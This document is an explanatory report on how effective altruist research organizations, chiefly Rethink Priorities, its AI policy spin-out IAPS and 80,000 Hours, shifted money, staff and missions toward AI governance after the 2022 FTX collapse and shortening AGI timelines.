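# How effective altruist research organizations shifted toward AI governance and strategy after 2022

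## The organizations before 2022 and what changed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research programme that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good. From the late 2000s, its supporters built research and advisory organizations, mostly in Britain and the United States, to compare charities, careers and classes of problems. After 2022, many of them moved staff and money to work on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and some stopped comparing AI with other problems.

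Charity evaluation came first. GiveWell, an American organization started in 2007, reads the trial evidence on health programmes in poor countries, estimates how much good each does per dollar, and recommends the few charities with the highest estimates. Animal Charity Evaluators does similar work for animal advocacy. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, named for the rough number of working hours in a career, advises people on which problems to work on.

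Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, began as GiveWell Labs, a GiveWell project to find good grants beyond the usual health charities. It became independent in 2017 and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its chief executive, Berger, wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Rethink Priorities, a research organization started in 2018, does studies for funders like these. In four years it grew from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to nearly 50.

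### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

EA funders usually decide which problems to consider by using a three-part test. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, describes it as an informal framework that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours have both used. Open Philanthropy chose its programmes the same way. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) describes a promising problem as some combination of important (it substantially affects many individuals), neglected (it gets little attention for its size, especially from other philanthropists) and tractable (a funder has clear opportunities to support progress).

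80,000 Hours turned this into arithmetic. In the version that Effective Altruism Concepts records, the rough value of work on a problem is the product of the three factors. The multiplication works if each factor has the right units:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The terms on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two problems, one obscure and one popular. Solving 1% of either does one unit of good, and 1% more resources solves 0.1% of either. A million dollars adds 10% to spending on the obscure problem and 1% to spending on the popular one, so it does one unit of good in the obscure field and a tenth of a unit in the popular one. In practice the factors overlap, since a problem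 is often tractable because nobody has yet done the easy work. The formula also implies that the estimated value of a grant changes whenever another large funder enters or leaves the field, which matters a great deal for what happened after 2022.

By the early 2020s, most EA organizations divided their work into three cause areas, which are broad classes of problems treated as units when allocating money or staff. These were global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could do harm worldwide, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. The third area included risks from AI, which Open Philanthropy had been funding people to work on since 2015.

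### Three kinds of prioritization

Organizations that say they "prioritize" may be doing quite different work. *Doing Prioritization Better* (Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations Team, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of prioritization.

Within-cause prioritization ranks interventions inside one cause area. For example, an analyst might ask whether a donor should buy malaria nets or malaria vaccines. Both protect the same people from the same disease, and the analyst can measure both in the same unit, such as years of healthy life saved. Much of the evidence comes from randomized trials.

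Cause prioritization ranks whole cause areas, such as global health and catastrophic risk, against one another. The short list of options saves time, and a search at this level can reveal a large problem that nobody had thought to include. But the analyst has to decide how many lives saved today are worth a 0.01% cut in the chance of human extinction, and no trial will settle that. A cause area can also rank first while having few projects ready for funding.

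Cross-cause prioritization ranks specific interventions or funds from different cause areas on one scale. For example, it might compare malaria nets with a cage-free campaign, in which activists press food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. One coalition that Open Philanthropy supports secured 141 new cage-free commitments in 2024. To compare those commitments with a shipment of nets, an analyst needs to know how many hens they reach, how much better a hen's life is outside a cage, whether companies will keep their word, and how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a child's death. The last of these depends on the analyst's worldview, the set of moral and empirical assumptions used to score the options. The Rethink Priorities team acknowledges that small changes in those assumptions can reverse the ranking.

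These distinctions matter for the turn to AI because an organization that works only on AI still prioritizes, but only among AI projects. However carefully its staff choose, they would not learn from that work whether the next million dollars would do more good in another cause. They lack cross-cause capacity, which is the staff and money available for cause prioritization and cross-cause prioritization together. This capacity was always limited. By the Rethink Priorities team's count for 2025, about nine-tenths of prioritization staff time at ten organizations went to within-cause work.

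### The complaint of 2020

People inside the movement had noticed the shortage of research comparing problem areas well before the organizations pivoted. An undated entry in Effective Altruism Concepts already said that this work had received "remarkably limited attention". Hilton, a former organizer of the London EA community, made the fullest version of the complaint in August 2020 in *The case of the missing cause prioritisation research*, a post on the movement's online forum. Hilton (2020) reviewed the organizations' published plans and graded the field on five kinds of work.

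| Kind of research | Mark out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Broad investigation and comparison of possible causes | 5 |
| Rankings under different ethical views | 0 |
| How to prioritize with political power or influence instead of money | 2 |
| Evidence on growth, policy change and long-run effects, beyond randomized trials | 1 |
| Practical work on how to affect the long-term future | 6 |

That makes 14 out of 50, or 28%. The marks are one person's judgement, and Hilton acknowledged having read websites without interviewing the organizations. To explain the marks, Hilton argued that researchers tend to decide what matters most and then specialize in it. GiveWell had a broader remit before it settled on global health. 80,000 Hours had moved to a list of priority career paths. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, had focused heavily on AI and set up the Centre for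 the Governance of AI (GovAI). Funding also encouraged specialization, because funders like to choose a cause and stay with it. Rethink Priorities had started out keen on practical prioritization research, but most of its output was about animal welfare interventions. Its staff said this was mainly because they had to follow funding.

The replies are as useful as the post because several came from people at the organizations it criticized. A member of the 80,000 Hours team said that about 10% of staff time would go to underlying research, and sympathized with the view that the community invested too little in it. A researcher at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford group of philosophers and economists, agreed that surprisingly little was getting done, but thought good work would look less like a ranked list of causes and more like an economist's model of the world, in which one varies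 the spending on each option and sees what improves.

Other commenters disputed this explanation and thought the research was scarce because it was hard. One gave the example of AI Impacts, which was founded essentially to compare causes. Its staff found almost no literature they could use to compare AI with anything else, so they began studying how fast AI was likely to develop. Hilton was unpersuaded, pointing out that AI strategy (research on which outcomes of the transition to advanced AI matter most and what could be done about them) was also hard but was progressing much faster.

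Both sides were probably partly right. AI Impacts shows how an honest attempt to compare causes can turn into research on a single cause without pressure from a funder, while Rethink Priorities is an example of funding changing an organization's direction. Either way, the pivots after 2022 reduced the already small amount of comparative research being done.

### What changed after 2022

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Effective altruists had looked mainly to two people for funding, Moskovitz and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, whom a jury later convicted of fraud. The FTX Future Fund, the part of the exchange's philanthropy that dealt with long-term risks, had started that February with plans to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. The fund's team resigned on 10 November.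 In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

The loss of the Future Fund, a big funder of AI safety, strengthened the case at Open Philanthropy for putting money into the field. Open Philanthropy's staff had been predicting that the fund would eventually grant tens of billions of dollars. Berger explained that when it collapsed, their estimate of future philanthropic money for catastrophic risks fell by more than half, so the value they expected from each extra dollar rose, as the formula above implies.

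A fall in Open Philanthropy's own assets pushed in the same direction. They lost about half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell, and had recovered only about half of that loss by March 2024. With less to spend, the staff raised the standard that a grant had to meet. They believed that many grants in global health and wellbeing (a division that also covered farm animals) were close to that standard, so a small rise would rule them out, while the best catastrophic-risk grants were far above it. An internal review that began at the end of 2022 concluded that marginal money should lean towards catastrophic risks, provided the staff could find good enough grants. This reasoning holds if the estimates are right, but the staff relied on their own judgement of how much the grants differed in value, and the value of a catastrophic-risk grant is much harder to check than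 that of a malaria net.

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after the Future Fund's team resigned. By the end of 2023, the British government had held an AI Safety Summit and the US president had signed an executive order on AI. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the laws, institutions and company practices that steer the technology, now had officials to advise. GovAI reported that the results of its 2023 survey of experts on safety practices at AI companies circulated widely among policymakers in the EU and the UK. This is GovAI's own account of its reach, but the summit and the executive order show that governments had become interested.

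Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, also moved earlier. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. In a survey of thousands of published AI researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than humans moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, to 2047. In 2020, the median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools public forecasts, was 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, two years later than the forecast a year before.

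By then 80,000 Hours was steering its readers towards AI careers, so it had a stake in the subject, though the review says none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) provides a useful check, reporting a panel survey from April and May 2026. The median expert put AGI at 2050, if it comes before 2100 at all. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, put it at 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, an AGI had to beat a 90th-percentile professional at nine-tenths of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human's cost. Over the previous nine months, the panel had raised its estimate of how much AI will affect society by 2040.

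The shortening of AGI timelines is well documented, and its timing matches the organizations' shift toward AI governance and strategy. Experts still disagreed about whether AGI would arrive by about 2030, so an organization that rebuilt its plans around that date risked being wrong.

### Fiscal sponsorship and spin-outs

Some of the changes that followed were legal ones that can look like changes of purpose. Under fiscal sponsorship, a registered charity legally houses and administers a project that sets its own agenda, so the charity can have a good deal of AI work on its books without having changed its own research. Many EA projects began this way. Rethink Priorities launched a fiscal sponsorship programme in 2022. For a fee, its staff handled budgets, accounts, contracts and hiring and oversaw the money, while each project's founders made the decisions. Epoch, which studies trends in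 AI, was an early client, and by 2023 Rethink Priorities was also sponsoring Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

The FTX affair led to the largest set of spin-outs, in which teams left their parent organization to become independent legal bodies. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities in Britain and the United States, housed 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid the FTX bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. It also announced that all its projects would become independent over the next year or two, because the events of 2022 had made the downsides of such centralization much clearer.

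80,000 Hours completed its own exit with two new British entities, each with its own board, and told users to expect no change in its programmes as a result (80,000 Hours, 2025). It had recently made a separate decision to focus more on AI careers.

### Four forms of pivot

The organizations that did change purpose went about it in different ways, with different effects on their ability to compare causes.

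- Separating an AI team. Rethink Priorities' AI policy researchers became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a body of its own. The parent keeps its other causes and the people who compare them, but loses whatever the AI team contributed in money and shared costs.
- Narrowing the whole mission. 80,000 Hours kept its name and its services and pointed them at AI. Staff who used to rank problems against each other now rank options within one.
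- Closing and restarting. The Forethought Foundation, which had supported academic research on global priorities, wound down, and a new organization called Forethought opened to study AI strategy. Here the old agenda simply ends, and its researchers have to find another home for it or drop it.
- Adding AI beside other causes. Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, had three staff choosing among AI projects and two choosing among nuclear ones, according to *Doing Prioritization Better*. An organization like this has to divide its money and attention between causes every year, so it needs some method of comparing them, even if the method is no more than a conversation among its leaders.

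## Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy

Rethink Priorities' AI policy team adopted a new name and its own research agenda in 2023, while the rest of the organization continued to work on animals, global health and comparisons between causes. The team remained part of the same legal charity for years afterwards, and in November 2025 Rethink Priorities was still calling the spin-out "upcoming".

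### The AI team in June 2023

In June 2023 the AI Governance and Strategy team at Rethink Priorities had 11 staff, and all its money came from foundations and individual donors. Its aim was to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The staff had recently narrowed their work to four workstreams, most of which had begun only that spring:

- Compute governance dealt with the specialized chips that companies need to train and run large AI models. One researcher was studying whether China could get around American export controls by making advanced chips at home or smuggling them in. Another was looking at mechanisms on the chips themselves that might block dangerous uses, or let developers prove what they had used them for.
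- The China workstream was one person, who studied the prospects for safety agreements between countries and for unofficial talks between experts.
- Lab governance dealt with safety practices at AI companies. Three people were preparing recommendations on subjects such as monitoring a model after release and shutting it down safely. They planned to publish new ones every two to four weeks.
- The US regulations group, also three people, planned to spend the next three months advising contacts at think tanks and in government who had the standing to influence American policy directly.

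The team's earlier projects had been slower and more general. They included a study of how large language models spread from one developer to others, and a survey on which medium-term goals the AI governance field should pursue. By mid-2023 the team's leaders thought they should do somewhat less of this work, because events were moving so fast that strategic research quickly went out of date. Governments had also become more worried about AI than the team had expected, and wanted more advice than the team's 11 people could provide.

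The team's leaders shifted some effort from companies to governments, and from clarifying the overall strategy to making concrete proposals. They also wanted to argue more for particular ideas, which meant becoming better known outside their own circle. They described most of these changes as small or moderate and said they might later reverse them. Still, the team wanted officials to remember it, which was an obvious reason to take a name of its own.

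### A new name inside the old charity

The relaunch came before the end of 2023. Rethink Priorities, the parent organization, said in *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* that it had launched the institute (IAPS) to reduce the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In a statement under the same title, IAPS staff said they had people in San Francisco, Washington, London and Oxford and would take no money from for-profit organizations. They planned to pursue their own research agendas and to provide quick briefings for decision-makers.

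Three teams replaced the four workstreams. The regulation team studied how to set up and run a government agency for advanced AI, and looked for lessons in how other industries are regulated. Work on compute governance continued, focusing mainly on American export controls. The China work became part of a broader international governance team. Lab governance no longer had its own team, which fits the shift towards governments that the leaders had described in June.

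Donors could now fund AI policy research through a named institute. Open Philanthropy granted the institute $2,916,898 for salaries and other running costs (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support*) and another $828,049 (*Institute for AI Policy and Strategy General Support (April 2024)*, 2024).

The AI Governance and Strategy department disappeared from Rethink Priorities' staff list, as did the Existential Security team, which had worked on threats to humanity's survival. A supporter publicly asked whether sponsored projects would now do all the work in these areas. Peter Wildeford, who had founded Rethink Priorities with Marcus Davis, replied that the people from both departments were continuing their work under a new banner that was better placed to have an effect. He said Rethink Priorities still worked on AI and existential risk through its own Worldview Investigations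 team and its fiscal sponsorship programme, which was supporting more than 50 people on AI projects. Wildeford was spending almost all of his own time on AI.

Those 50 people worked for the sponsored projects, not for an AI department within Rethink Priorities. The parent organization helped the projects with fundraising, communications and strategy, but could not direct their research. Wildeford also explained that Rethink Priorities did not pass unrestricted donations on to sponsored projects, so anyone who wanted to fund their work had to earmark the gift. Donors to Rethink Priorities' general fund were therefore no longer paying for the new institute's research, long before the two organizations legally separated.

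### Two changes of leadership

Davis and Wildeford had run Rethink Priorities as joint chief executives since they founded it. Around the end of 2024, the organization announced that Davis was now sole chief executive. Wildeford, the founder more drawn to AI, stayed on to work on AI projects and no longer had to help run the animal welfare and global health departments. Wildeford also remained chief advisory executive of IAPS, which the announcement called a think tank "sponsored" by Rethink Priorities. The organization attributed the change to its opportunities for growth, Wildeford's expertise and interests, and developments in AI.

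The announcement put the staff at more than 60. That figure is a headcount, and it is unclear whether it includes IAPS, so comparing it with the nearly 50 full-time equivalents of the early years does not show whether the organization grew through the split.

IAPS changed its leadership in the second half of 2025, announcing its new director in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. Marron had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, and had joined IAPS in October 2024 to run policy and engagement. Wildeford became chief strategy officer, responsible for long-term vision and research priorities. The new managing director, Zoe Williams, had been a research manager on the 2023 team. The people and much of the subject matter had carried over from Rethink Priorities, but the executive director now came from government,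 which IAPS wanted to influence.

### The legal status of IAPS

None of this made IAPS a separate legal body. In Rethink Priorities' yearly account of its results and plans, published in November 2025, Davis, Greig and colleagues (2025) listed the "upcoming spin-out" among the extra demands on their operations staff that year and wrote that IAPS would become fully separate in 2026. A shorter version, Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (2025), names IAPS among nine young projects the sponsorship programme was supporting, along with Apollo Research and Truthful AI, a group that studies deception in language models.

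IAPS had still not separated from Rethink Priorities by mid-April 2026. Its *Governance* page then described it as fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities, a registered charity in California, whose operations department handled the institute's operations and whose board it answered to. That is the latest clear public statement of IAPS's legal status. Neither organization appears to have announced a completed separation by early December 2026. Both had planned it for that year, so it may have happened without an announcement, but it is safer to describe IAPS as a sponsored project preparing to separate.

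The organizations are partly responsible for the confusion about dates. In a comment on the November 2025 report, a reader asked why the AI team had been spun out and why Rethink Priorities now wanted to start another. Davis called the reader's understanding "roughly correct" and explained the decision as if it were already in the past. According to Davis, both organizations had thought they could achieve more separately, partly because they needed different kinds of operational support.

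That explanation is thin, and Davis did not expand on the other reasons. The two organizations plausibly need different support, since Rethink Priorities runs surveys and builds cost-effectiveness models while the institute briefs policymakers in Washington. The institute may also find it easier to get a hearing on chip exports without a parent organization known for its research on insect welfare, though that is a guess.

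The change that mattered for research came in 2023, when the AI staff got their own agenda. From then on, Rethink Priorities' researchers could compare AI policy with other causes, but the people working on AI policy belonged to a body that had no reason to make the comparison. The legal separation changes who carries the liability and runs the payroll, but it will probably affect which questions anyone studies much less than the 2023 change did.

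### What IAPS studies and for whom

By November 2026 IAPS was organizing its research into three areas, which its *Securing a Positive Future in a World With Powerful AI* calls frontier security, compute policy and international strategy. Frontier security covers the effect of autonomous systems on the balance between cyberattack and cyberdefence, technology for making AI dependable in high-stakes uses, and preparation for AI-driven threats to public safety. Compute policy still deals with chips, including ways to enforce export controls and hardware features that would help with enforcement. The international staff follow the competition between the United States and China and study the government bodies that several countries have set up to deal with AI safety.

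One of the institute's featured reports addresses a gap in export controls on advanced chips. The controls restrict sales, but a customer abroad may be able to rent time on the same chips through a cloud service. IAPS proposes a framework for stepping up the government's response to that risk. Another report sets out a strategy for a future in which AI models may do a growing amount of research themselves, with the aim of steering an effective share of it towards safety and security. Both reports address a specific problem and make a proposal that somebody in government could adopt, which is the kind of work the 2023 team had decided to do more of.

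The institute writes for readers in Congress, the executive branch, industry, universities and civil society. Marron (2025), in *IAPS 2025 Year in Review*, described its job as helping policymakers understand new AI capabilities and the trade-offs they bring. The year's highlights included research on AI agents, cybersecurity and chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of bad behaviour. For 2026, Marron wanted to study how the federal government, the states and private companies should divide oversight, and how to govern AI in critical infrastructure when nobody has settled who is accountable.

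The institute has changed how it describes its purpose as its audience has changed. At launch, its mission was to reduce risks from advanced AI. Three years later, IAPS offered to help policymakers and industry leaders "protect innovation" while dealing with large risks and opportunities in AI, national security and geopolitics. An organization that wants both parties in Washington to listen might well choose those words whatever its staff believe. IAPS has continued its research on chips throughout, so the new wording is weak evidence that its priorities have changed.

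The institute now prioritizes only within a single cause, deciding, for example, whether a researcher should spend the next six months on cloud computing or on emergency planning.

### What Rethink Priorities kept

The parent organization, Rethink Priorities, kept a broad focus. Its *2026 Funding Opportunities* gives estimated expenses for 2025 and how much more money each department thought it could use by the end of 2026.

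| Area | 2025 expenses | Share of total | Room for more funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Welfare | $1,595,000 | 28% | $2,185,000 |
| Global Health and Development | $1,035,000 | 18% | $1,785,000 |
| Worldview Investigations | $825,000 | 14% | $2,000,000 |
| Surveys and Data Analysis | $355,000 | 6% | $305,000 |
| AI Strategy | $25,000 | 0.4% | $525,000 |
| Core Operations | $1,915,000 | 33% | $2,500,000 |
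| Total | $5,750,000 | 100% | $9,300,000 |

Excluding core operations, about 69% of the spending went to animals and global health. The Animal Welfare team worked on fish, shrimp and insects as well as more familiar farm animals, and helped 18 organizations draw up a shared plan for fish welfare in Europe. The global health team finished 12 commissioned projects for clients including the Gates Foundation and Open Philanthropy. Its researchers spent only 5% to 10% of their time on questions they chose themselves, and hoped to raise that to 20% in 2026.

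Comparing these figures with earlier ones is risky because the totals cover different things. The table leaves out the fundraising staff, the team that runs the sponsorship programme, a new group that works across departments, and IAPS. Davis and colleagues also gave a "core budget" of $7.5 million for 2026, assuming no growth. That is $1.75 million more than the table's total for 2025, and the difference presumably comes mostly from items the table omits. The core budget also excludes IAPS and the sponsored projects, so a 2023 spending total that included the AI department would look large beside it even if every other department had stayed the same size.

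Rethink Priorities forecast that its sponsored projects would spend $7,695,887 in 2025, more than all the departments in the table combined. Four of the seven projects that Davis and colleagues profiled worked specifically on AI safety or policy, and a fifth ran workshops for students on risks from AI and biotechnology. The sponsorship programme received 40 expressions of interest during the year, and its staff planned to prioritize AI when taking on new projects in 2026. The charity had arguably moved heavily into AI if all the money passing through it is counted, but the work its own managers directed was mostly on animals and global health.

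Its managers also have limited control over that balance, since donors have already tied most of the money to a project or a cause. According to Davis and colleagues, the main institutional funders typically give no unrestricted money. For example, Hannah Tookey of the Animal Welfare team expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate work by the end of 2026, all from donations restricted to that purpose. She said that unrestricted money was very limited and that none of it would go to projects specifically on invertebrates.

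So the table is a poor guide to what Rethink Priorities' researchers think is most important. It mostly reflects what funders were willing to pay for, which the staff had already complained about in 2020. The small figure for AI is not evidence that the researchers compared AI with other causes and judged it less important.

### Digital minds and the Worldview Investigations team

Rethink Priorities' Worldview Investigations team compares causes. Its philosophers and quantitative researchers study how to weigh the welfare of different species, and how much risk a donor should accept for the chance of a very large benefit. They also build tools that show donors how the answers change the best use of their money. One, the moral parliament, lets a user choose several worldviews and see how a set of projects fares under them. In 2025 the team released a version that users can adapt to almost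 any worldview and list of projects.

Since the AI staff left for IAPS, this team has also been the core organization's main group for AI research, and it has become more interested in AI. Three of the six achievements that Davis and colleagues listed for the team in 2025 were about AI. The researchers developed a Digital Consciousness Model, which assesses AI systems for traits associated with consciousness. They also produced what they called the first systematic estimate of how many digital minds there could be by 2050, and worked with outside fellows on technical AI research. The other three were the moral parliament update, several papers on prioritization (one about how much short AI timelines should affect it) and models of how local effective altruism groups grow.

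The consciousness model combines many theories of consciousness in a single framework, so the team did not have to choose one. The theories differ about which features of a system matter, so the same AI system may look like a serious candidate for consciousness under one theory and a very poor one under another. This disagreement is not expected to be settled soon. New York University's Center for Minds, Ethics, and Policy held a workshop on the model with people from universities, research nonprofits and major AI companies.

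Some of this work still compares causes. If AI systems can suffer, and there may soon be a great many of them, their welfare could be a cause area alongside global health and farm animals. The team made its estimate for 2050 to find out how large that cause might be. Rethink Priorities is unusually well placed to study this question because it has spent years researching whether shrimp and insects have experiences that matter.

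The team planned to begin the AI Cognition Initiative in 2026. It continues the research on digital minds and adds a technical project on the risk attitudes of AI systems, meaning how willing a system is to gamble on a big gain when it could have a smaller one for certain. The researchers intended to create a benchmark for these attitudes, test whether they change when a system deals with more reckless AI agents, and look for ways to adjust them. This work could be useful to people building AI agents, but it would do very little to help a donor choose between funding AI safety and malaria nets.

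The same small staff does both kinds of work. The team estimated that it could use up to $2 million by the end of 2026, including $825,000 to expand cross-cause prioritization and $130,000 for work on the social and policy consequences of digital consciousness. The first request equals the team's entire spending in 2025. The researchers wanted to identify the uncertainties that most affect how donors should divide their money, study those in depth, and recommend an allocation. They said that few funders support such work, and that donors' choices would directly affect how much time the team gave to each subject. If donors fund the AI work but not the prioritization work, the team will shift towards AI without anyone having decided that it should.

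The plans for 2026 also included an Interdisciplinary Research Hub, which was to help prepare advice for new donors and work on questions that span departments. The hub would draw on existing staff, and Davis and colleagues said it formalized an arrangement they already had, so it might not add to cross-cause capacity.

Other departments have taken up AI as well. The Surveys team interviewed experts and polled the public about the use of language models, with support from Open Philanthropy. The global health team put AI at the top of its list of subjects for independent research. The Animal Welfare team proposed a $75,000 study of how farming might change over the next 10 to 50 years, including what would happen if AGI came to run factory farms. These projects concern AI's effects on problems the departments already cared about, so researchers can take AI seriously while still working on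 animal welfare or global health.

### A second AI strategy team

Rethink Priorities also decided to rebuild some of the AI research capacity that had left with IAPS. In 2025 the new AI Strategy team was still mostly a proposal. It spent about $25,000 that year, less than half of one percent of the total in the table, and had $15,000 left at the end of September. Rethink Priorities asked for $270,000 to employ two full-time equivalent researchers for a year, or $525,000 for four. Even with four, the team would have had little more than a third of the staff of the 2023 team.

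Davis justified the restart by saying that plenty of AI work remained beyond Washington-centred policy research, and that Rethink Priorities might have an advantage in exploring new research areas and helping new groups get started. The staff planned to map the organizations working on AI safety and governance, look for gaps, and test their assumptions on researchers, policy advisers and philanthropists. They would also write short memos on neglected questions, such as which AI tools for reducing risk deserve more work. Where they found a gap, they might help start a project to fill it, such as a system for AI companies to share safety information.

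Much of this is the research on strategic clarity that the earlier team chose to do less of in June 2023. Its leaders had reason to change focus when governments suddenly wanted advice, and they had said they might return to strategic questions later. By then, though, most of them worked under another name for a different audience, which left the parent organization to fill the gap. The restart is therefore less odd than the reader who questioned Davis thought. It also suggests that splitting off a successful team can leave a need for some of the work that team used to do.

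The new team was still meant to choose among AI projects, so it would not directly add to the capacity for comparing causes. It could help indirectly, because anyone comparing AI with global health needs a realistic idea of what the next million dollars for AI would buy, and a careful map of the field would be a reasonable place to start.

### Plans for 2027

Rethink Priorities still covered a wide range of subjects in 2026. Its *About Us* page listed animal welfare first among its cause areas, followed by global health, catastrophic risks and AI. Its posts that year included a database of ways to help wild animals, a study of AI on fish farms and a discussion of whether AI can be conscious. It also opened a Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among different causes, and helped the University of Cambridge organize a week-long fellowship on digital minds in August. That month Rethink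 Priorities was advertising for a director of global health, at $154,000 a year, and for someone to find out where AI tools could reliably help its researchers.

In late 2026 the organization published plans to expand its global health, animal welfare and worldview teams the following year so they could take on emerging priorities across causes, including those arising from transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society). It said that its mission had changed little since 2018 but that the environment it worked in was changing.

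Rethink Priorities expects transformative AI to change what is worth doing for animals and for people in poor countries, and it wants specialists in those fields to work out how. The plan implies that the organization does not see the approach of transformative AI as a reason to wind down its other work, though the organization could still compare this position with the view that AI has made other causes secondary. The promise to expand the worldview team is less clear, since the extra staff could spend their time comparing causes or studying digital minds.

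The plans also depend on donors, and at least one from the previous year started smaller than planned. In November 2025, the Animal Welfare team asked for $100,000 to train about five fellows in research on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. By March 2026, Rethink Priorities was running the programme as a pilot with two fellows.

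## 80,000 Hours and its turn to advanced AI

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that the whole organization would put its active effort into helping people make advanced AI go well. Unlike Rethink Priorities, it did not set up a separate AI team.

The decision mattered to people in other causes because many of them had found effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. In a review of its work from 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) cited the movement's 2024 survey, in which 59% of respondents said the organization was important for getting them involved, making it the most common answer. In the same survey, 34% listed it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections.

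### The ranking of world problems

80,000 Hours gives free career advice, and its most important advice is to work on a very pressing problem. Its staff publish a ranked list of such problems, which they assess by scale, neglectedness and tractability. They think extra work on the top problems can be 100 to 1,000 times as valuable, in expectation, as extra work on a familiar cause such as education in rich countries. They also think a job that suits someone better can multiply that person's impact by as much as 100, so they don't tell everyone to work on the top problem.

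80,000 Hours explains beside the list that the order depends heavily on the reader's worldview. Someone who cares nothing for animals or future generations, but expects AGI as soon as 2030, might still put AI and pandemics first because both threaten people alive today. AI would seem less pressing, and factory farming and global health would move up, for a reader who rejected the 2030 date, the focus on extreme risks, the concern for future generations and the willingness to support work with a small chance of success. If that reader also thought that animals don't matter, global health might come first.

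Co-founder Benjamin Todd recounts in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that the organization began with global health and later turned to pandemics and AI. AI has topped its list of problems since 2016. That year, the staff rated AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, the lowest-rated area, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. They fully recommended only three areas: AI risk, promoting effective altruism, and research on prioritization itself.

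Even so, the staff kept working on lower-ranked problems. As late as October 2024 they published new rankings of factory farming and climate change, and podcast hosts were still interviewing guests about global health, wild animals and insects.

### The announcement of 20 March 2025

80,000 Hours (2025) announced the change on the movement's online forum. Its main premise was that leading AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. The staff called this timeline "far from guaranteed". They also argued that people who entered the field soon could have more influence than later entrants, because few people were working to reduce the risks and governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for the technology.

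The staff had cited the Metaculus forecast for AGI as evidence of when AGI might arrive. A commenter pointed out that an AI could meet that question's criteria by passing a few tests, such as assembling a complicated model car, without doing a job that takes days or weeks. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said the staff had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. This defence is reasonable because the strategy needed only a serious chance of AGI by 2030, but a large movement in a poor measure is still weak evidence about the date.

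The organization set four priorities for 2025:

- The staff would spend more time learning about advanced AI, how its risks were changing and what could reduce them.
- They would explain to the public why the risks matter and how people can help, through articles, the podcast and a new video programme.
- They would connect people with jobs, by expanding the headhunting service, approaching promising candidates directly and drawing attention to important vacancies.
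- They would build a faster internal culture, with more automation and more staff to produce content.

Existing articles and episodes on other subjects would stay online, though the staff might promote them less, and new ones would have to meet a much higher standard. In the version of *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* posted on 80,000 Hours' own site in April, the staff said they would judge an idea by how much it helped AI go better, rather than by how closely it concerned AI. An article on engineered pandemics could qualify, for example, because AI may make such pandemics easier to cause. The staff expected to do little or no research on careers in unrelated causes, and acknowledged that this would leave those causes more neglected.

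80,000 Hours gave a number only for the podcast. In the comments on its announcement, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez said that about 80% of releases over the next two years would probably be about AI, compared with around 12 of the 38 episodes (32%) on the main feed in 2024. The September 2025 review counts 45 interviews for 2024, so the two figures must use different definitions, but the planned share was more than twice the 2024 share on either count.

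The announcement was vaguer about what would make the organization change its mind. The staff said they would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing the overall approach. They planned to decide which signs would show that the strategy was failing, such as new information about the course of AI or their ability to influence it, and to review their goals after 2025.

### What changed in each programme

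80,000 Hours had grown quickly in the two years before the shift. The review gives these figures:

| Measure | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 36.8 |
| Costs | $6.66 million | $10.38 million |
| Website visits | 4.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Podcast listening hours | 275,000 | 375,000 |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 |
| Vacancies on the job board | 4,317 | 5,498 |
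| Headhunting searches | paused | 129 |

How much each programme changed depended on how much time covering other causes would take away from AI work. Adding a malaria charity's vacancy to the job board takes little time away from finding AI jobs, but an article about malaria would take weeks that a writer could have spent on AI.

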